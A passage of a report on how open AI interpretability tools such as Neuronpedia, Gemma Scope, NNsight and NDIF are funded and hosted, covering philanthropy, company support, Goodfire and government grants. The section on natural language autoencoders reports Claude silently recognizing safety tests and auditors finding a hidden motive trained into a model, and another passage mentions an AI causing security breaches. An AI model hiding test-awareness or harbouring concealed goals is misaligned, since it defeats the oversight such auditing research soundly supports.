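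In early 2025 Lin and his colleagues stopped most major changes to the site for about two months so they could clean up the code, document it and check its security before publishing it. On March 31, 2025, the team released the code with more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, including over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Outside researchers, who had been waiting for Decode's few engineers to add support for each new method, could now add it themselves.

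At Lin's 2024 budget, two months of work cost about $42,000. The release brought in no money and made the site easier to replace, because anyone can run a private copy with their own model and data, or combine Neuronpedia's web pages with a different server for running models. The team also has to be more careful about changing its database, since a change could break other people's copies. Lin thought the biggest risk was that the code would be too poorly documented for others to use, and he expected his own team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

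The site's team has changed more than its purpose. Bloom now leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute, and Tigges has left. Lin and Chanin sign most of the 2026 announcements, sometimes with outside collaborators.

Their output has nevertheless grown. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists eight releases between January and November 2026. The June release let visitors explore more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, across 37 models. The November release added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. The new engine, interp-engine, lets the team host larger models and allow more requests. Lin expects to keep it up to date because Neuronpedia relies on it.

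It is less clear how secure the money is. Lin has closed the 2024 request because Decode's situation has changed, and it doesn't appear among SFF's published recommendations for 2025. Decode may simply not have applied, or may no longer have needed the money. Its site, which researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind use, still depends on a few people and on grants that funders have to renew.

### One funder or three

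A simple example shows how much depends on renewals. Suppose a project's only funder renews each year with probability 0.8. The chance of getting through five renewals is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Now suppose the project has three funders. Each renews with probability 0.8 in any year and may return after refusing. If they decide independently, all three refuse in the same year with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If any one of them can cover the costs alone, the project gets through five renewals with probability 0.992⁵ ≈ 0.96.

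Three funders can be worse than one. Suppose each funder independently has a 0.8 chance of renewing its grant each year. A project with one funder then has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 chance of staying funded for five years. If three funders each pay a third of a budget that can't shrink, all three must renew every year, and the chance falls to (0.8³)⁵ ≈ 0.04. If any two of the three grants are enough each year, it is 0.58.

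Funders may also stop giving at the same time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a crash in which all three refuse to renew, and that in other years they decide independently. To keep each funder's overall probability of renewing at 0.8, its probability in a year without a crash must be 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. The project's chance of having at least one grant in each of five years then drops from 0.96 to 0.59.

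| How funders decide | Any one grant is enough | Two grants needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 96% | 58% | 4% |
| Independently, except in a shared crash | 59% | 50% | 10% |
| Always the same way | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A cheap project, such as a library that costs $100,000 a year, gains most from having several funders because any one of them could cover its costs. In 2024, Neuronpedia was closer to needing two grants.

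Longer grants make a project more likely to last, even when it has only one funder. Six years of work require five renewals with annual grants but only one with three-year grants. If each renewal has an 80% chance of being approved, switching to three-year grants raises the project's chance of lasting six years from 33% to 80%.

### How far giving depends on AI company valuations

A shared crash is a realistic worry because much of the expected new money is shares in AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected roughly $40 billion a year in new giving, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That widely repeated figure would still be less than 10% of all American philanthropy.

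Berger used an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year gives $37 billion. The calculation assumes that both companies list, that their shares hold their value, and that donors spend quickly. Only a small part would go to AI safety, and Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much it would receive.

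Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

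The pledge's value depends on Anthropic's stock price and would fall to $56 billion if the stock halved. The pledge also doesn't specify how much will go to AI safety or when. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have given away their fortunes, although he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This describes future funding better than the money maintainers have received so far. The main fortune behind Coefficient came from Facebook, although Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, and he and his wife reportedly moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. If the foundation and Anthropic's employees become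 major funders, a project could have three separate donors whose ability to give falls in the same week.

Coefficient says it is spending faster partly to give organizations time to hire and plan before an expected increase in donations. If those donations arrive late, several larger organizations could seek renewals at once, and maintainers of small tools would have to compete with them. If the donations arrive on time, the shortage of grantmakers may get worse, which would make regranting more useful to maintainers who need $100,000.

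### Two precedents from scientific software

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, ran one of the largest programs that funded the maintenance of scientific software. According to CZI's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, the program made 193 grants worth $51.8 million, an average of about $268,000. The Kavli Foundation and the Wellcome Trust also contributed. Recipients included NumPy and pandas, which many scientists use to work with numbers and tables. NumFOCUS, a charity that sponsors both, praised CZI for funding maintenance, which few funders did.

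All the projects CZI funded produced technical work such as code. Nearly half also collaborated with other open-source projects, and many reported that the money helped them recruit contributors. Maintainers of mature projects usually felt able to handle the programming but wanted more help with project management, building a community and finding lasting support. The evidence is weaker on how much difference the money made, because CZI reviewed its own program and relied partly on what recipients told it. It had also chosen projects that were already widely used, so their many citations don't show what the grants achieved.

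The program's sixth call for applications closed in October 2023, and CZI's page for the program does not currently advertise another. CZI's grant to OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up messy data, paid for several years of work and ended in December 2025. OpenRefine had no way to keep its developer, whose contract ended two months later, and it reports that it now has no active grant. It has cut its annual budget to about $50,000, with $30,000 for a managing director and $20,000 for events, software licenses and small payments for technical tasks. A $25,000 donation covers half of this budget. Better-known projects such as NumPy may have found it easier to replace their CZI funding.

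Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In July 2023 its creator, Leonardo de Moura, and others founded a focused research organization, a nonprofit set up to solve a specific technical problem in a limited time. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use and self-supporting, with money from the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin. The five-year term gave the organization time to hire a team and improve the software before it had to find permanent funding.

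Lean has attracted larger gifts but does not yet have an income of its own. In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, pledged $5 million each to Lean FRO and Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*, Lean FRO's half will pay for new features, including a better interface between ordinary mathematical writing and formal proofs.

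Unlike most interpretability tools, Lean also has companies whose products depend on it. Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics, uses Lean to check its model's answers. *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean the backbone of Harmonic's mission. The company's $300,000 gift was 6% of what Gerko gave. Unless companies give much more, Lean will probably still need philanthropists when the five years end in July 2028.

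## Support, investment and contracts from AI companies

Harmonic gave money to Lean because its product depends on Lean. AI companies seldom support interpretability tools this way. They mostly give trained models, code and staff time. Their largest known payments in the field have gone to other companies, not to the maintainers of free software.

### Trained models and code

Google's two Gemma Scope suites give outside researchers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that few of them could afford to train. In return, Google gets research on its own models. A student who wants SAEs for every layer of a model will probably choose Gemma, and the student's findings are then available to Google.

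Google can't revoke the suites' CC-BY license for anyone who follows its terms. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models have a separate license that lets Google restrict uses that break its rules. In practice, the bigger limit is that Google trains each suite once and leaves most of the later work to others. For example, Neuronpedia refreshed its AI-written labels for the first suite's features in fall 2025, more than a year after Google released the suite.

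Anthropic's main contribution in 2025 was code for circuit tracing, a method for following a model's computation from the prompt to the next word. The method relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The software replaces parts of the model with transcoders, calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final answer, and draws the result as a graph. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Texas feeding into features for Austin. A researcher can then switch off the Texas features and see whether the answer changes.

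Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski led the work as Anthropic fellows, and Decode built the interface on Neuronpedia. Anthropic supplied the method and paid the fellows, but the first version also relied on Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 2 2B from Google, a rival, and on TransformerLens, a library maintained with charitable donations. Hanna has continued to work on circuit tracing with Neuronpedia in 2026.

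### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic released in May 2026 try to remove a step that SAEs and circuit graphs leave to trained researchers, which is working out what the features mean. Anthropic's *Turning Claude's thoughts into text* (2026) describes a system made from three copies of one language model. The first copy stays fixed and supplies an activation x. The second, the verbalizer, turns x into a passage of text. The third, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation:

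x → text → x̂.

The score is higher when x̂ is closer to x. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so Anthropic instead trains the verbalizer and reconstructor together to raise this score. The descriptions are poor at first and become more informative during training.

A high score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in the text is true. In one example, an NLA description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which did not contain it. Anyone can catch such an error by reading the prompt, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

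Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognizes safety tests without mentioning it. The descriptions contained such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations. This comparison does not rule out the possibility that the verbalizer, itself a copy of Claude, describes a test-like scenario as a test even when the original model did not recognize it as one.

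In another experiment, automated or human auditors had to find the hidden motive that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

Anthropic reports that "an auditor", which it does not describe further, found the implanted motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with NLAs, without seeing the training data that had implanted it. Without NLAs, the auditor succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even when other interpretability tools were available.

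Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because the training code and trained NLAs that Anthropic released are only for open models. On Neuronpedia, they can edit either side of a conversation with Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B and read descriptions of the resulting activations. They can also train NLAs for other models and submit them to the site. Lin and Chanin have asked for help with reliable benchmarks that are hard to game. Such benchmarks would also be useful to Anthropic.

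The two soon found that the verbalizer could also label SAE features, a use the release had not covered. Its labels were passable for some features and cost less than asking a frontier model. When they gave the reconstructor an existing label, its output was almost always a poor match for the SAE feature. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and could not explain why the labels sometimes worked.

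Cost limits what outsiders can do with the free service. A user may make 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that limit of 1,920 tokens an hour, reading every token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 52 hours. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, the servers would generate 576,000 tokens an hour for a single user at the limit. Anthropic considers NLAs too expensive for reading whole long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training.

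Anthropic can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, but it can stop improving the code or training NLAs for new models. Outsiders would then have to pay for reinforcement learning on two copies of each model they wanted to interpret.

### Credits, fellowships and staff time

Fellowships are the most valuable in-kind support with published terms. For its mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The total is roughly $125,000 per fellow, more than the estimated cost of a full-time maintainer for a year. Anthropic's researchers also mentor the fellows. The company gets research it wants and four months to assess people it might hire.

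A four-month fellowship is long enough to release a working tool, such as the circuit-tracing library, but it is a poor way to maintain one because users keep reporting bugs after the stipend ends. Hanna's later work on circuit tracing was lucky for the library's users, since such fellowships don't guarantee continued work.

Credits for using commercial models are smaller and have fewer uses. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits through its Researcher Access Program. These credits pay for a model's outputs but give no access to its activations, so an interpretability project can use them mainly for work such as labeling features. At a tenth of a cent per label, $1,000 would pay for a million labels, enough for one fortieth of the 40 million pages that Decode planned for Gemma Scope.

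Companies can end such programs quickly, with little warning to maintainers who rely on them for regular income. In December 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants, one of which later helped to fund Neuronpedia. The program also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024.

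### Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, has raised far more money than any of the projects behind the free tools. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That status doesn't oblige it to publish its tools or stay independent.

Goodfire's early products were fairly open. In December 2024 it launched Ember, a hosted service that let users read and change features inside Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The company promised to publish the SAEs behind the service within weeks, and did so in January 2025. It had used one of Anthropic's published research updates as the starting point for the SAEs' design.

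Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the smaller model's SAE and 3.5% from the larger model's before publishing the SAEs. Some were dead features, which never activate. Goodfire judged others harmful, mostly features for graphic descriptions of crime. A researcher using these SAEs to study how Llama represents violence would miss some of the most relevant features.

In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire did not publish how much Anthropic invested. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire planned to expand its research, develop Ember and work more closely with frontier model developers.

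Goodfire's next round, in February 2026, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names B Capital as the lead investor and lists eight others, including Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Anthropic isn't named, but the list ends with "and others", so it is incomplete. The round raised nearly three times as much as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's scientific software program gave out over five cycles.

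Investors expect a return, so Goodfire needs customers. One early customer, Prima Mente, had built a model for detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, a signal the existing literature had not covered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire also says it halved AI hallucinations in one recent project.

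Goodfire's current product, Silico, began as an internal tool and gives customers an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam. That is far cheaper than hiring Goodfire's own engineers, which can cost more than $1 million, but five seats still cost $60,000 a year, the same annual rate at which Bryce Meyer worked on TransformerLens. Goodfire has promised special prices and grants for safety researchers.

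| Tool | First offered | Who can use it | If Goodfire ended its support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for two Llama models | January 2025 | Anyone who accepts Meta's license terms | Downloaded copies would still work |
| SAEs for DeepSeek R1, the DNA model Evo 2 and an image model | 2025 | Anyone can download them | Downloaded copies would still work |
| Ember | December 2024 | Launched for outside researchers and companies; current access is unclear | Users would lose the service |
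| Silico | 2026 | Customers who request access | Users would lose the service |

Goodfire has not withdrawn its published SAEs. Six are still on Hugging Face, though it has not updated any since August 2025. It continues to publish some data, including a set of activations from a robotics model in fall 2026. The slower pace may reflect a move to other methods as much as a wish to keep its work private. Neuronpedia has hosted the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B since fall 2025, so researchers can search its features without using a Goodfire product.

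Goodfire also benefits from open infrastructure. In September 2026 Ai2, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, described how Goodfire had used its open training code and data to trace a model's unwanted behavior to individual training examples, which let Goodfire test targeted fixes. This work required the original examples, so the model's weights alone would not have been enough. Goodfire has also gained staff from the nonprofit side, including Curt Tigges, formerly of Decode, who is listed among its team members on Hugging Face.

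### OpenAI's offer and the work that followed

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times the startup's February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The same article reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

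Goodfire reportedly declined to sell itself to OpenAI because it thought it could do more good outside the company. A sale would have given OpenAI control over Silico, including its price and who could use it, and other AI companies might have stopped letting Goodfire examine their models. SAEs that people had already downloaded would not have been affected.

On November 16, OpenAI announced a smaller arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire and three other organizations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor and debug training runs and look for alignment problems.

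Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", a description that fits the terms. By contrast, Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, promises independent findings to both the company and the public.

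OpenAI gets specialists and a platform it did not have to build, while Goodfire can test its methods on unreleased models and on training runs in progress. OpenAI controls that access, and if the access ends, Goodfire can't continue the work elsewhere because nobody else has the models. Users of free tools benefit only if Goodfire publishes a method in enough detail for them to rebuild it.

### What companies do better

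Company money allows work at a scale that the free tools rarely reach. In February 2026 Goodfire described collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, more than twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF hosts. Google trained SAEs on every layer of five models. A small nonprofit would struggle to do either, even with a grant for computing, because it would also need engineers who can run hundreds of chips and store petabytes of data.

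Companies can also act on a result immediately. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. Anthropic also used NLAs in its safety audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. An outside researcher who found a similar fault in an open model could publish the finding, but would have to wait for the developer to fix it in the next version.

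These are good reasons for companies to do interpretability research and share the results, but weaker reasons for the rest of the field to depend on those companies. A company picks methods that suit its own models and problems, and a free suite of SAEs makes SAE research cheaper than research on methods that have no published suite. Students may then choose a topic partly because Google has already paid for the SAEs. If the company later changes its priorities, they are left with tools for aging models.

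### After Google lowered the priority of SAEs

Google DeepMind changed its mind about SAEs in March 2025. Its interpretability team had tested whether they could help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. They did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that computes a single score,

s = w · x + b,

from an activation x. Training sets the weights w and the number b so that harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. The team decided to put less work into SAEs and more into other approaches.

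This was a reasonable response to a disappointing result, and a philanthropic funder might have made the same choice. But the test did not settle whether SAEs are useful for other purposes. An SAE can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe needs labeled examples of a feature chosen in advance. Outsiders who wanted to find unexpected features had reason to continue working on SAEs.

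Google continued to release SAEs with Gemma Scope 2, which came out later the same year and was larger than the first suite. Neuronpedia's catalogue now includes Qwen Scope, a suite from Alibaba, and SAEs that Andy Arditi, an independent contributor, trained for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model. OpenAI has contributed models trained with most of their weights set to zero so that their circuits are easier to read.

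The newer SAEs cover much less of each model than Google's Gemma Scope 2, which covers all 188 layers of its five models. In May 2026 Lin and Chanin announced SAEs for eight models from the Qwen and Olmo families. Alibaba provided the SAEs for three of the models, Adam Karvonen for four and Bartosz Cywiński for one. Neuronpedia's release covered one middle layer of each model.

SAEs for one layer are enough for many experiments, such as steering a model or checking whether it represents a particular idea, but circuit tracing needs more because it follows a computation through the whole model. Research on SAEs therefore continued after Google changed its priorities, but the change showed how few others produce complete suites. Google may or may not train a full suite for Gemma 4.

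A charity could pay for a replacement, since the computing for the first Gemma Scope would cost about as much as one maintainer for a year. It would also have to find a team able to do the work and accept that the suite would need replacing when researchers moved on to the next model.

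## Government grants and publicly funded computing

Governments support open interpretability infrastructure with grants, which pay for staff and software, and with free computing time on public supercomputers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared inference service at Northeastern University, gets both from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Its NSF award is $9 million, a hundred times the $90,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund gave for a year of work on TransformerLens.

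### How NDIF runs an experiment

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the researcher copies the activation at the end of the word "Colosseum" over the matching activation for "Louvre". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

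NNsight, the library in which the researcher writes this experiment, doesn't carry out the instructions line by line. It first records them all as an intervention graph, which sets out what values the experiment takes from the model, what it does with them and where it puts the results. If V is the set of values that the model computes and A is the set of operations it performs, the experiment adds values V′ and operations A′ of its own. Two sets of links join the experiment to the model:

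getters G ⊆ V × A′ and setters S ⊆ V′ × A.

A getter passes a value from the model to the experiment, such as the activation for "Colosseum". A setter passes a result back to one of the model's later operations. These links must not form a loop. For example, an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 has already finished.

For a remote run, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as text, and the server queues it for the right model, which is already in memory. NDIF splits its largest models over several GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the parameters and receives the whole graph. When the experiment uses an activation, the server assembles it from the pieces on each GPU, makes the change and splits the result again. The researcher gets back only the values marked for saving.

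A user's change to the model lasts only for that run, so the next user gets the original model. Garcon, Anthropic's in-house tool, lets researchers run any code on a model. That makes it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each needs a separate one.

A researcher can also bundle many runs into one request. For instance, NDIF can train a linear probe on the servers that host the model and send back only the finished probe, so the researcher does not have to download the activations. At 16-bit precision, one activation vector from each layer of Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens.

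### What sharing saves

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples, first on a machine reserved for one user and then through NDIF.

| Model | Step | Reserved machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Loading | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Patching | 0.3 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Loading | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
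| Llama 3.1 70B | Patching | 2.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

NDIF was faster only because it already had the model in memory. The patching itself took longer because the request and results had to travel over a network. The paper describes remote runs as faster for models of 3 billion parameters and up, but its measurements on the older OPT models support this only if loading time counts, since patching alone was slower through NDIF at all eight model sizes. With Llama 3.1 70B, a researcher who kept a reserved machine running would catch up with NDIF after about 115 batches.

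NDIF was about as fast at ordinary text processing as Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a model. It was much faster at activation patching, because Petals had to send activations to the user's computer and back in the middle of each run.

To most researchers, cost matters more than a few seconds. The cost of one experiment is roughly

c = P × s / (3600 × u),

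where P is the hourly price of the machine, s is the experiment's length in seconds, and u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. Suppose a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs rents for $24 an hour. A researcher who rents it for a four-hour afternoon and runs 20 experiments of five seconds each uses it for under 1% of the time and pays $4.80 per experiment. If many researchers share the server and keep it busy half the time, each experiment costs about 7 cents.

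The saving depends on having many users, but more users also mean longer waits. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, because NDIF handled the requests one after another. If 100 one-second jobs arrive together, the average user waits about 50 seconds.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to run several users' experiments in the same pass through the model. Commercial services already do this with ordinary requests, but interpretability experiments are harder to combine. *OrigaMI* (2026) gives the example of an experiment that reads an activation at one layer and changes a later layer only if that activation meets some condition. The server has to make each user's reads and changes at the right points without slowing down the other users' experiments.

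### Current models and users

NDIF runs on one node of eight H200s and six nodes of four A40s, an older Nvidia GPU. In mid-2026 it listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which probably means that the two larger models have to load before use. The hardware would explain the difference, because the H200 node has about 1,130 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for either of the larger models but not both. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek R1 needs about 670 at 8-bit precision.

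The time savings that the paper measured may not apply to the models that outside researchers can least afford to run themselves. Sharing still saves them from renting a node to run those models.

NDIF counts more than 110 papers that use the service or NNsight, and over 1,200 members in its online discussion group. These figures don't measure how many people use the shared GPUs, because NNsight also runs on researchers' own machines. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes Workbench, a web application that lets people run experiments without writing code. NDIF charges nothing, but it restricts the GPUs to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator.

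### The $9 million award

NSF announced the award in 2024 but has committed the money in installments. The federal record reproduced in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows $1,609,400 committed at the start and a total of $6,191,643 by August 2025. That was 69% of the announced total about a third of the way through the term, leaving $2.8 million for NSF to commit later.

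NDIF's $9 million award averages $2.25 million a year over four years and also covers a national training program. NDIF lists five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager on its team, so one person doesn't have to answer every user question and fix every broken server, as Johnny Lin did when he ran Neuronpedia alone.

The computing comes separately, from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* announced that the project would use DeltaAI, a new cluster. NDIF now lists Delta, another NSF-funded machine at the center, as its host. Renting the H200 node at $24 an hour would cost about $210,000 a year, or 9% of the award's yearly average, so people are probably the larger cost even for a service built around expensive GPUs.

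Some of the people who worked on the project had private funding. In their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving for supporting six of the authors, including NDIF's director, David Bau. Manifund's regrantors supported a seventh.

NDIF has an external advisory board of 11 people, all from universities or their supercomputing centers. The board advises on strategy and researchers' needs, while Northeastern holds the award and NSF decides whether to keep funding it.

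The award ends on April 30, 2028. The closest thing to a public plan for afterwards is Bau's (2024) memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, which he wrote two months into the project. He describes the NSF service as a pilot for later "commercial or regulatory deployments", in which several organizations would host models, some of them closed. Neutral hosts would protect the secrets of both model makers and users. The memo doesn't include a budget or identify who would pay.

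NNsight would still work after the award ends because it runs on users' own machines, though somebody would have to maintain it. The shared service would need a new host or a new source of money. Another university could run it using NDIF's code if it had the GPUs and staff.

### A European copy

A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany followed NDIF's public guide to set up a compatible server with eight 48 GB Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025, *eDIF*). They ran a pilot from May 12 to June 25, 2025, as part of a master's program. The pilot drew 29 applicants, from whom the group chose 16 researchers from seven European countries.

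The server held three models at a time. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained took five GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter one took two, and GPT-2 Small took the last. GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters, so it used about 1% of its GPU's memory. The software couldn't put a second model on the same GPU, a kind of waste that affects small pools most.

Use of the pilot grew slowly and peaked near the end at over 700 requests in a day. If each request took five seconds, they would take less than an hour in total. The GPUs may therefore have been idle most of the time even on the busiest day, which would raise the cost per experiment.

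Participants rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and everyone who answered wanted it to continue. Half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person estimated more. These fractions are consistent with only six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The survey shows that some specialists found the service useful, but it can't show how much demand there is across Europe.

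The pilot also had technical problems. Some downloads of activations took up to 30 minutes. Models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed, and the server sometimes froze. The team had no automatic way to work out how many GPUs a new model needed, so they used trial and error.

A side experiment on a supercomputer with AMD GPUs at Friedrich-Alexander University produced the most useful result for other countries. The model code needed only small changes to run on those GPUs, but the supercomputer's rules caused more trouble. Each job has a fixed time limit, while an inference service has to stay on and wait for requests. The rules also bar the packaging software that NDIF uses, for security reasons, so the team had to rebuild part of the system. A government with plenty of GPUs may therefore be unable to host a service like NDIF unless a supercomputing center permanently sets some aside,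 as NCSA has.

Ansbach agreed to keep the server running for selected users. When Heithoff and colleagues wrote, they were negotiating for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University and had started talking to possible funders. The grant application they mention was for new interfaces that don't require programming, not for running the server.

### The National AI Research Resource

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models for any kind of AI work. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024 with companies and other federal agencies. In its first two and a half years, it served about 900 research teams and educators. Interpretability is one of its stated goals, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* presents NDIF as one of the projects that use NAIRR resources.

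The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a permanent Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the center will run a single website for requesting resources, coordinate the organizations that provide them, train and support users, and collect their feedback.

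These tasks don't include buying GPUs. The $35 million comes to $7 million a year, or about $7,800 per team for all the center's services if demand stays at 900 teams. The computing has to come from federal machines and companies. According to NSF, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support for the pilot, including $24 million in computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together, the pledges exceed the Operations Center's five-year budget. If the companies didn't renew them, NSF would still have a website and a support desk, but much less computing to allocate.

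The type of contribution matters as much as its value. Researchers can use the computing from Nvidia and Microsoft to run an open-weight model and read and change its activations. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to Claude. Ordinary access through such credits and offers doesn't include activations.

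The center's listed tasks also don't include paying the people who maintain research software. An eligible researcher could use NAIRR computing to test TransformerLens on the large models that its developers have so far checked only in miniature versions, but the library's maintainer would still need a salary from another source.

### Grants for research

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), pays mainly for research. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers are Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, several philanthropic funders, and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies.

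The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after outside experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals. Companies' money so went through a public selection process before reaching researchers, although UK AISI doesn't describe what say the backers had. The three projects it highlights are all new research: an AI system designed to be safe, an economic theory of how to control AI, and a more predictable training method. Grants can pay for people and computing, so a research team could use one to build a tool, but a maintainer who only wanted to fix bugs would find it harder to show how the work advances alignment.

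AI Forge is a program run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the US military's research agency. It covers interpretability, methods for keeping AI systems under control, and resistance to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies neglect many problems that matter for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. According to NSF's *AI Forge*, a forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose, fund and manage research projects led by universities. A nonprofit will administer the forum.

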